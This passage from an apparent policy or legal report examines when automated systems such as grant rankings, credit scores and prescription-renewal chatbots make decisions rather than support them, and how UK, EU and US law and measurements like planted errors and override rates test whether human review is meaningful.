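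Applying the engineers' standard to physicians would require more of a signatory than a patient group direction does. A physician in responsible charge of Doctronic's renewal system would have to work on its questions while the company was still writing them, and keep records of the choices made. They would also need the power to reject the system before launch and any later changes to it.

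## Telling whether a system supports a decision or makes it

A physician in responsible charge of a prescription system first has to know which decisions the system makes, and the supplier's description isn't enough to tell them. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, reported on how more than 30 employers use automated recruitment tools. Many of the employers called the tools decision support, but according to Inside Privacy (2026), a law-firm blog, the ICO found that the tools often made the decisions in practice, with no meaningful human involvement.

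The employers may well have been sincere. A manager who interviews ten candidates and hires one has made a real decision and can easily forget the 200 people whose CVs the software already rejected.

### Following one case from start to finish

A reviewer can find where a decision is made by following a case through the whole process and listing every point at which the possible outcomes for the person affected narrow. The reviewer then identifies who or what fixed the result at each point. It may have been someone who looked at this case, someone who set a rule in advance, or software that made its own assessment.

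Suppose a city council has money for 60 hardship grants and receives 400 applications. Software scores each one from the applicant's income, rent arrears, household size and written statement, then ranks them. Staff have time to read only the top 100, and they choose the 60 recipients from those. The council would probably say the software helps its staff prioritise.

| Point in the process | How it narrows the options | Who or what fixed the result |
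|---|---|---|
| Application form | People who can't apply online never enter the process | The manager who chose an online form |
| Completeness check | Software returns forms with missing documents, and some applicants then miss the deadline | Staff, who wrote the list of required documents |
| Ranking | Each application gets a place from 1 to 400 | The software |
| Cut-off | The council refuses everyone below 100th place | A manager chose the number, but the software chose the people |
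| Reading | Staff refuse 40 of the remaining 100 | The staff |
| Amount | The software fills in £400, which staff may change | The staff if they consider the amount, otherwise the default |

The software's scores determine which 300 applicants are refused, even though a manager set the cut-off at 100. The applicant in 250th place is refused because of their score, and nobody at the council knows whether their case was weaker than the one in 90th place.

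A ranking can decide who gets help only when staff time or money runs out. If staff read all 400 applications and had money for everyone who qualified, the order would affect only how long people waited, although someone could still lose their home during a long wait.

Filters remove cases without comparing them with each other. If the completeness check also rejected bank statements it judged to be unclear, the software would be making its own assessment, and an eligible applicant with a poor phone camera might never reach the ranking. Default settings determine the outcome when nobody changes them. If staff leave the default £400 unchanged in 58 of 60 awards, the default may have set most of the amounts, though staff might also have thought £400 was about right.

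Software can also decide by choosing which cases a person sees. A doctor decides the prescription renewals that Doctronic's chatbot escalates, but the chatbot decides all the others by not escalating them. Mapping the process would also show that, even before this selection, the list of questions limits what the chatbot can detect.

### How much the outcome depends on the output

Courts have also had to determine where a decision is made, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts some automated decisions. Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on someone.

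The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which predicts how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information to its clients, who made the decisions.

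The CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that producing a credit score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse almost all applicants whose scores are too low. Under the ruling, the decision happens before any bank employee is involved, so an employee's signature on the refusal doesn't make the score any less automated.

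The CJEU was also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

The test depends on what the recipient does with the output, so the same score could be a decision at one bank and only information at another. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, considered it less clear that a score is a decision, and noted that the court had relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. Anyone who applies the ruling to a different system will need evidence of how its users act on the output.

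The system clearly makes the decision on the 300 grant applications that staff don't read, since all of them are refused. Whether it also makes the decision on the 100 they do read depends on how closely the awards follow its ranking. If the winners are the top 60, the staff may be adding very little.

Britain now has its own version of these rules. The ICO's draft chapter on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), defines a decision as any conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage someone's rights. Even a video service's recommendation of what to watch next counts. But software that only applies a rule someone has already set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards, does not make a decision. A lettings platform makes decisions when it judges would-be tenants on their payment behaviour and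 their previous landlords' ratings, because it evaluates each person.

As in EU law, the decision must also be solely automated and have a significant effect. Refusing a public benefit is significant because it has a legal effect. For a decision not to count as solely automated, the ICO expects a person to be involved in every case before the outcome takes effect, so occasional spot checks or having designed the system are not enough. The council could not show human involvement in its 300 refusals by reading ten of them or by naming the manager who bought the software.

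The 100 applications that staff read look more like another of the ICO's examples, in which a clocking-in system flags an employee's lateness and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO treats that warning as the manager's decision. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the consultation closed only in May, so the final guidance could still change these examples.

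### What the supplier built the software to do

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. These duties will apply from December 2027. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it is meant to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work a person has already completed;
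- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that comes later.

The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, behaviour or economic situation.

Suppliers assess their own systems, under the supervision of national authorities. To help them, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. The guidelines are not binding, but they interpret the exemption narrowly. A system qualifies only if it does not materially influence the outcome, and a supplier can't obtain the exemption just by adding a human reviewer.

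In the European Commission's examples, small differences in what a system does can change whether it is exempt. Sorting school applications by the grade each child is applying for is procedural, but scoring or ranking them probably isn't. A chatbot that tells a benefits officer an applicant's age can be exempt, provided the officer reviews the information. If it answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility, it is high-risk, even though the officer makes the final decision. Splitting a system into modules that look harmless doesn't make it exempt, because the modules are assessed together under the guidelines.

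The council's ranking closely resembles an example that the European Commission classes as high-risk, a system that assesses applications for income support and prioritises them when resources are limited. The ranking also profiles applicants, which by itself rules out the exemption. The completeness check might be exempt if it is separate from the ranking. Software that only chose which officer should handle each application would not be on the high-risk list.

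However, high-risk status does not show that the software made the decision. The European Commission would also classify as high-risk a system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud, even if an officer investigates every flag. A flag can delay or suspend a claim, so regulating the system makes sense, but the officer may still be the one who decides whether the claim was fraudulent. Article 6(3) is therefore more useful for drawing attention to early steps in a process than for identifying who decided.

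### Whether a professional can check the reasons

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

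The FDA, which regulates medical devices, explains what independent review requires in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). It recommends telling professionals in plain language what information the software used, how its developers built and tested it, and which patients their data came from. The output should also show anything missing or unexpected in the particular patient's data.

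The professional needs enough time to use all this. The FDA warns that urgency makes automation bias worse, and it says that software for urgent decisions fails the criterion. For example, it does not plan to enforce the device rules against some software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble, but it would regulate a version that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined how urgent is too urgent.

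The council's list differs from the prioritised list of treatments that the FDA accepts as support. A doctor with a treatment list can see all the options for the patient, whereas the council's list does not show 300 of the people.

The American test is for medical software, so it applies to grant software only by analogy. If the software shows the reasons for each score, an officer who reads the 60th application can check them and disagree. The same reasons might be available for the 250th, but nobody opens the file. If a supplier sold the software for choosing which applications to read, it would intend the council to rely on the software for the rest, so the software should fail the test. The same software might pass if it were sold to offices that read every application, because the test concerns what the software is intended to let people do. A council could later stop reading most of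 the applications without changing that result.

### Where the tests disagree

| Test | What it turns on | The 300 unread applications | The 100 applications staff read |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA ruling | How strongly the user draws on the output | The software decides | The software decides if awards closely follow the ranking |
| UK draft guidance | Whether a person assessed the case before the outcome applied | The software decides | Staff decide if they really assess each case |
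| AI Act, Article 6(3) | The supplier's intended purpose | High-risk, with no exemption | High-risk, with no exemption |
| US device law, by analogy | Whether a professional can check the basis | Not support | Support if the software shows its reasons |

The tests mostly give the same result for the 300 cases but different results for the 100. The AI Act classifies the system as a whole, so careful reading by staff doesn't change the classification. Under the other tests, the same software can decide some cases and only support a decision in others, which describes the council's process more accurately.

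The rules would also give different results if a charity used the same software to give away its own money. The software would fall outside the AI Act's category for public benefits, because the charity would not be acting for a public authority. Some applicants would still be refused without anyone reading their applications, and the British rules could still apply if losing the grant affected them seriously enough.

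Or suppose the council dropped the scoring and ranked people by declared income, lowest first. By the ICO's reasoning about payment cards, the council arguably made the decision when it set that rule. The AI Act might not apply either, since it covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The person in 250th place would be no more likely to have their statement read than under the scoring system. But a manager could explain and defend a rule of lowest income first much more easily than a score that software worked out from a written statement.

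### Does any influence count as deciding?

The category of decisions may seem too broad to be useful if it includes video recommendations. Software has ordered, summarised or highlighted nearly everything an official reads. People influence each other's decisions too, and nobody says an expert witness decided a case just because the judge found their evidence convincing.

The law's requirement of a significant effect deals with part of this objection, since it excludes most video recommendations. But that requirement doesn't help with a tool that slightly influences something important, such as one that corrects the spelling in grant applications. For those cases, a better test is how often a different output would have changed the outcome.

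The applicant in 250th place has no chance of a grant, because staff read only the top 100 applications. They fund 60 of those, so moving this application to 50th place might raise its chance to around 60%, or less if the low ranking was accurate. The council can estimate how often the ranking matters by mixing 50 randomly chosen unread applications with the top 100 and asking staff to assess them all without seeing the scores. If staff judge 10 of the 50 to be as deserving as the applications they fund, that suggests about 60 of the 300 unread applications are equally deserving, which is as many as there are grants. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 100.

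The council could give a second team the top 100 applications in random order, without scores. If the two teams choose different winners, the ranking may be the reason, but people also disagree anyway. So the council would need to know how much two teams differ when both can see the ranking.

Comparing outcomes in this way is more reliable than counting how often people agree with the software. A bank might refuse most people with low credit scores because it can see the same unpaid debts that lowered the scores. Raising the score without changing the debts would then change few outcomes, so the score would matter less than it seems to from the refusals alone.

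None of the four legal tests sets a percentage. A sensible starting point is to treat the software as making the decision if a different output would usually have changed the outcome, and as supporting it if that would rarely happen. Between these cases, an organisation should be readier to say that the software decides when a wrong result would do more serious harm.

The rate should be calculated only from cases in which the output could affect the decision. An alert for dangerous drug combinations seldom appears, so it changes few prescriptions overall, but doctors may change the drug nearly every time they see the alert. Averaging over all prescriptions would make the alert look unimportant.

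By this test, an expert witness whose opinion nearly always settles the case would also count as deciding it. That seems right, and it is one reason courts let the other side cross-examine experts. The applicant in 250th place can't cross-examine a ranking, so someone at the council has to be able to answer for it.

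## Checking whether the law requires a person to decide

Whether a council may let software refuse the applicant in 250th place depends partly on where the council is. A council in an EU country would probably need a statute authorising this. A British council usually wouldn't need one, as long as it gave applicants a way to challenge the result. In a country with no rule on automated decisions, only ordinary law, such as discrimination law, would apply.

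Anyone placing an AI system should sort each decision it makes into one of three classes.

| Class | What the law demands | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved to a person | A person must make the decision, however accurate the software is | Closing a delivery rider's account in the EU; refusing to cover a treatment as medically unnecessary under a Californian health plan |
| May be automated with safeguards | The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them challenge it | A British lender's automatic refusal of a loan; the same refusal in the EU if an exception applies |
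| No specific rule | Only general law applies, such as the law on negligence | Choosing which streetlights to repair first |

One system can make decisions in more than one class. Rules for a particular field can also change whether a person must decide. For example, exam regulators have their own requirements, and some countries have statutes on automated administrative decisions.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

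Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain significant decisions made solely by automated means. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU treated this as a prohibition rather than a right that someone has to invoke, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects.

There are three exceptions. Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces them in the version that Britain inherited from the EU, which Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes as very similar to the EU's own. An organisation may automate the decision if:

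- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- a law requires or authorises it and lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights;
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person affected give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The EU sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

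The council has no contract with its grant applicants. It could ask for their consent, but someone who can't pay the rent is hardly free to refuse. The council would therefore need a statute that allows it to automate the decision.

An online lender can more easily use the contract exception, but it has to show that automation is necessary. On a strict reading it isn't, because the lender could hire staff to read the applications, even though that would be more expensive.

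### Proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle this point in the lender's favour, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, by letting companies rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that changing the necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards. The objection has some force because, although the three exceptions would remain, contracts cover loans, insurance and jobs, which include many of the private-sector decisions that matter most to people.

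The proposal has since lost support. In the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, an early compromise text appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their position on 21 October. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises that position and lists several changes to the GDPR but none to Article 22. In the European Parliament, a joint draft report from two committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier committee draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

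None of this is final, because negotiations can start only when Parliament has adopted its own position. In late November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported that it had not yet done so. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to do so in February. Until the EU passes an amendment, organisations there must follow Article 22 as it stands.

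### The UK's more permissive rules

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

Under British law, an organisation can now automate a significant decision using almost any of the legal grounds for handling personal data. It no longer needs a contract, a statute or explicit consent. The exception is "recognised legitimate interest", a ground for purposes such as responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people. A charity that relies on this ground to handle reports of neglect couldn't let software alone decide what happens to the people in them.

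Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) notes that the EU has not loosened its restrictions on automated hiring. An employer that operates in both the UK and the EU might therefore let software reject candidates in London, with safeguards, but need a person to assess the same candidates in Dublin.

Limits closer to the old ones remain for sensitive data. Under the British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a significant decision that relies even partly on such data may be solely automated only if it meets one of two conditions. The person must have explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision, or the decision must serve a substantial public interest and be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

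The rule could apply to the council's ranking because of the word "partly". The council's software scores each applicant's written statement, and many people who fall behind on rent will mention an illness. If those passages affect the scores, the ranking is based partly on health data. Asking for consent would not help much, because applicants would also have to agree to the use of all the other data, including rent arrears the council already had on file. The council could stop the software from using health information, but then the ranking would ignore illness, which is one of the best reasons for giving someone a grant.

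A British version of Doctronic would have the same difficulty renewing lisinopril prescriptions. Every renewal uses health data, so the company would need to have the patient's explicit consent or show a substantial public interest.

Article 22D lets ministers change how far the rules reach by making regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case. They could rule out a ten-second review, or they could declare it sufficient, which would take decisions reviewed that way outside the safeguards.

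### The four safeguards

LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's public bodies, distinguishes two legal roles for human review. Review can determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, and it can be a duty the organisation owes to the people affected. Under the British rules, a council's refusal of an application falls outside Article 22C if an officer properly assesses the application first. Otherwise, Article 22C requires four safeguards.

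The council must give applicants information about the decision. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that under the ICO's draft guidance a general privacy notice is not enough, and that people need to know which factors influenced their own result. The council should therefore tell the applicant in 250th place what affected their ranking, for instance that the software had counted only one month of arrears. A useful letter would also give the cut-off.

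The applicant must be able to make representations, which means giving their side. They might reply that the council's figure is out of date and that they owe four months' rent.

The applicant can also obtain human intervention from the council. This gains the applicant little if an officer only runs the application through the software again. The officer needs to read the file, including the new evidence, and have the power to award a grant.

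Finally, the applicant can contest the decision. A challenge is useful only if the council has kept some money back, because an officer who upholds it after all 60 grants have gone out has nothing to award. The same problem arises with jobs and school places.

Police and other law enforcement bodies have similar duties under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, but they may withhold the safeguards when, for example, telling a suspect about a decision would prejudice an investigation. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This requirement is sensible, since people can't challenge a decision they don't know about.

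The guidance on this still appears to be a draft. The ICO said it would publish a final version in the summer of 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, but there is no sign that it has. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is due afterwards and probably won't take effect until 2027. The code will matter more than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account. A new Information Commission has replaced the ICO, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026), so a different body will finish the work.

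### People who oversee high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's duties cover high-risk systems whether or not their decisions are solely automated. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias.

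Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisations must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months.

Neither article generally requires a person to make each decision. One trained official could oversee software that handles thousands of applications, stepping in when something looks wrong. That might satisfy the AI Act, but without meaningful human involvement in each decision, the organisation could still break Article 22 of the GDPR. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for some policing and border work.

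These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed them. Systems used in areas such as education, employment and essential services must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI used as a safety component in products covered by existing EU safety laws must comply from 2 August 2028 (McGinley, 2026, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*).

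### Decisions that only a person may make

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through apps, such as delivery riders and drivers. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or make any other decision that harms the worker as much. Software can still allocate deliveries or report that a rider keeps arriving late. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

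The platform must give written reasons for such a decision and provide a contact person the worker can discuss it with. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. The directive also protects the people who oversee the software from being dismissed or disciplined for doing that job. Overriding the software may cost their employer money, so they need protection similar to what Boeing's employees needed when they certified their own company's aircraft.

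California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health plans and insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make those decisions after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The restriction does not apply to approvals, so an insurer can let software approve a knee scan but needs a clinician to refuse one.

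In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 because he considered its restrictions too broad. The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The legislature took up the subject again in 2026, so employers should check the current law before they let software dismiss anyone.

### Laws that require a person but not a name

Most of these laws require an organisation to involve a person or make one available, but not to name them. The British council must enable the applicant to obtain human intervention, which any suitable officer could provide. The AI Act requires organisations to assign overseers, but the people affected have no general right to know who the overseers are. The platform's contact person comes closer to being a named accountable human, because the worker has someone to talk to, but that person's job is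 to explain a decision that someone else may have made.

California's rules for health plans go furthest. When a plan denies a treatment, its written notice to the patient's doctor must include the name and telephone number of the professional responsible, so the doctor can call that person to dispute the denial. This requirement is older than SB 1120, but the two complement each other, since a name on a denial would mean little if software had made the decision.

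Even this requirement makes a named person accountable only for the individual case. If the insurer's software wrongly flags hundreds of knee scans as unnecessary, the clinician who signed one denial may not know about the others or be able to change the software. An organisation could comply with every law in this section without naming anyone accountable for the rules its software applies.

### Should the law reserve decisions to people?

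The best argument for reserving decisions for a person is that safeguards help only the people who use them. Suppose, as before, that 60 of the 300 applicants whose applications nobody at the council read were as deserving as the winners, and that 15 of the 300 challenge their refusals. If those 15 are typical, review will find about three of the 60. Deserving applicants may be more likely to complain, which would raise that number, but people who are ill or about to lose their homes may also be the least able to write a good letter. If a person had to decide every case, applicants would get a human decision without having to complain.

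People can also notice things that the software has no field for. A platform's software might record that a rider abandoned three deliveries, while a manager who rings the rider learns that the road had flooded. An organisation also has less to gain from careless refusals if each one takes staff time. This matters more for insurers, which save money when they deny care, than for a body that gains nothing from refusals.

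But reserving a decision for a person takes time, and this may harm applicants. At 20 minutes each, the council would need 100 hours to read the 300 applications, compared with five hours to review 15 challenges. Without more staff, it would have to pay the grants later or read each application faster. A law that requires a person to decide can't easily make them think, and a rushed officer who follows the ranking makes the decision in name only. This may even leave the applicant worse off, since in Britain the council might then claim that the four safeguards don't apply.

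Reserving a decision for a person can also do harm when the software makes fewer mistakes than the staff. If officers wrongly refuse 8% of eligible applicants and the software wrongly refuses 5%, requiring officers to decide leads to three more wrongful refusals per hundred eligible applicants. The average may hide a group for whom the software does much worse, which is a fair argument for reserving the decision. The council can test for that, but it has little reason to run the test if the law reserves the decision whatever the results.

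These arguments support reserving a few decisions for people, rather than whole fields. Dismissals and denials of care are good candidates because they do serious harm that a later appeal may not undo, and the relevant facts are often missing from the data. SB 1120 also limits the burden of human review by leaving approvals to software.

Requiring a person to decide only refusals would not work everywhere, though. The council has 60 grants to give, so each approval leaves less money for the other applicants, and an officer who reads only the refused applications can't compare them with the approved ones. With lisinopril, the dangerous mistake is wrongly approving a renewal, and such a law would leave approvals to the chatbot.

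## Testing whether human review changes outcomes

A British council's duty to give its grant applicants the four safeguards depends on whether an officer has properly assessed each refusal. The officer may sign the same letter with or without that assessment, so the council has to find out what the officer does before signing.

### Measuring the ICO's criteria

In its draft guidance, the ICO lists five criteria for meaningful human involvement and tells organisations to record how the person was involved. The ICO does not quantify the criteria, but an organisation can find a measure for each.

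| What the ICO expects of the reviewer | What to measure | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome | Time per case, and whether the outcome has already taken effect | Reviewers finish faster than anyone could read the file |
| Can influence the outcome | Override rate | Nobody has changed an output for months |
| Has the discretion and authority to change the decision | How often managers reverse an override | Overriding needs a manager's permission, but accepting does not |
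| Has the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Reviewers miss a kind of error that the supplier warned about |
| Considers the relevant data | How often reviewers open evidence outside the system's output | Reviewers see the score but rarely the application |

A planted error is a wrong output that the organisation deliberately puts in the reviewers' queue and stops before it affects anyone. The council could take 50 applications that an experienced panel considers deserving, give them low scores, and count how many of those scores the officers correct. The errors should resemble those the software makes, because absurd ones are easy to spot. Officers shouldn't know when the test is running, because they would probably read more carefully during it.

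Planted errors are the most informative measurement in the table because the council already knows the right answer. Time and file access can show that review has failed but not that it works, because an officer may spend 20 minutes on an application and still follow the score.

### Employers who thought people were deciding

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight.

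*Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's March 2026 recruitment report, describes frequent evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Employers had generally told the ICO that managers had to look at candidates' scores and choose by hand who went through. For low-scoring candidates, the software probably made the decision, even though employers called it decision support.

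In the ICO's case study, a tool rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager issued them. A successful candidate in the same round may have had a careful human review.

So an average can hide the problem. If a manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and three seconds on each of 180 red ones, the average is about a minute per candidate, even though most candidates got three seconds. An employer should calculate every measurement separately for the candidates it rejects.

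The employers took part voluntarily, as Inside Privacy notes, so they are not a representative sample. Those willing to show a regulator their hiring process may well be more careful than the rest. Some employers also know that nobody reviews their rejections. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts without meaningful human involvement, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026). Uber has appealed.

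### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and a blood test in 2021 confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill because it considered the test medically unnecessary. One of the company's doctors had signed the denial letter. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that this doctor had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

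Cigna used a system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. An algorithm flagged claims that didn't match the company's list of accepted tests and treatments for particular illnesses, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 denials.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

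The system also made it profitable to deny small claims. A conventional review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014 the company estimated that adding a test for nerve damage to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and it went ahead. Cigna predicted in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial.

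Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. That point is fair, since van Terheyden did get his test, although a patient who expects a bill may skip the next one. But Cigna did not explain what a doctor can examine in 1.2 seconds, or answer detailed questions about the figures. The Hospitalist reports that two members of Cigna plans in California have since sued, alleging that the company fails to review claims thoroughly and fairly.

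The reporters could not establish how many claims the system approved, so their figures don't give an override rate. Even without one, the time spent per case is strong evidence that the human review was inadequate.

Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. A deficiency would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter referred to the patient's records, so that review might have passed a check of whether the doctor had opened the file, even though the independent reviewer considered its conclusion wrong.

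### How review can add errors

Suppose a service like Doctronic's handles 10,000 renewal requests, and its software gets 500 of them wrong. Physicians review every output and catch 40% of the errors, which removes 200 and leaves 300. But they also wrongly overturn 1% of the 9,500 correct outputs, which adds 95. Patients get 395 wrong decisions instead of 500, so the review helps.

If the physicians are rushed and catch only 15% of the errors, they remove 75, leave 425 and add the same 95, for a total of 520. That is 20 more errors than if the service had sent out the software's answers without review.

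In general, let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

If the software errs in 5% of decisions and reviewers wrongly overturn 1% of its correct ones, they must catch more than 19% of its errors to reduce the total number of errors. This threshold rises as the software improves. If an update cuts the software's errors to 100 in 10,000 decisions, physicians who catch 40% of the errors remove 40 but add 99 by overturning correct decisions.

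| Situation | Errors before review | Caught | Added | Errors after review | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch 40% | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 | 2.95% |
| Reviewers catch 15% | 500 | 75 | 95 | 520 | 1.7% |
| Better software, reviewers catch 40% | 100 | 40 | 99 | 159 | 1.39% |

A service should repeat its tests after every major update to its AI system, because physicians whose review improved outcomes before the update can worsen them afterward without changing how they work.

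The table also shows why a low override rate proves nothing by itself. The rushed physicians change 1.7% of the outputs and leave 520 errors. Perfect physicians would also change 1.7% if the software made only 170 errors, but they would leave none. A high rate is no better evidence. Reviewers who overturned 5% of outputs at random would leave about 950 errors, so a manager who demands more overrides may get worse decisions.

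The rate at which reviewers reject outputs is still useful as a warning sign. ADGM's *Data Subject Rights*, guidance from Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, recommends monitoring how often reviewers accept or reject outputs. If the rejection rate suddenly falls, a manager should check whether reviewers have stopped reading the outputs.

The service can test fairly easily whether review helps by having an independent panel judge each case in which the reviewer changed the output. The panel decides which answer was right without knowing which came from the software. For the rushed physicians, the panel would examine 170 cases and favour the software in 95 of them. This measures the net effect of review without requiring the software's overall error rate. It doesn't show how many errors the reviewers missed, so the service still needs to plant errors to measure that, and it needs to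 plant many. If reviewers catch 15 out of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%, so the service couldn't tell whether it was above or below the 19% threshold.

Errors are rarely equally bad, so the service should weight them by how much harm they do, not just count them, before it decides whether to keep the review. The review may be worth keeping if the 75 errors that the rushed physicians catch are dangerous renewals and the 95 they add are needless refusals that send patients to their own doctors.

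### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found that some trained radiologists did little better than a 15% catch rate. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

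| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The study also compared right advice with wrong advice, rather than with no advice.

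A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Experience seems to protect people from being misled by the AI in both studies, though more completely in the second.

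Training people to use AI may not be enough to protect their judgement from its errors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which physicians trained to use AI could consult ChatGPT-4o. Those given advice containing deliberate errors diagnosed less accurately than those given error-free advice, even though nobody had to use the chatbot.

Showing reviewers the system's reasons doesn't reliably help either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

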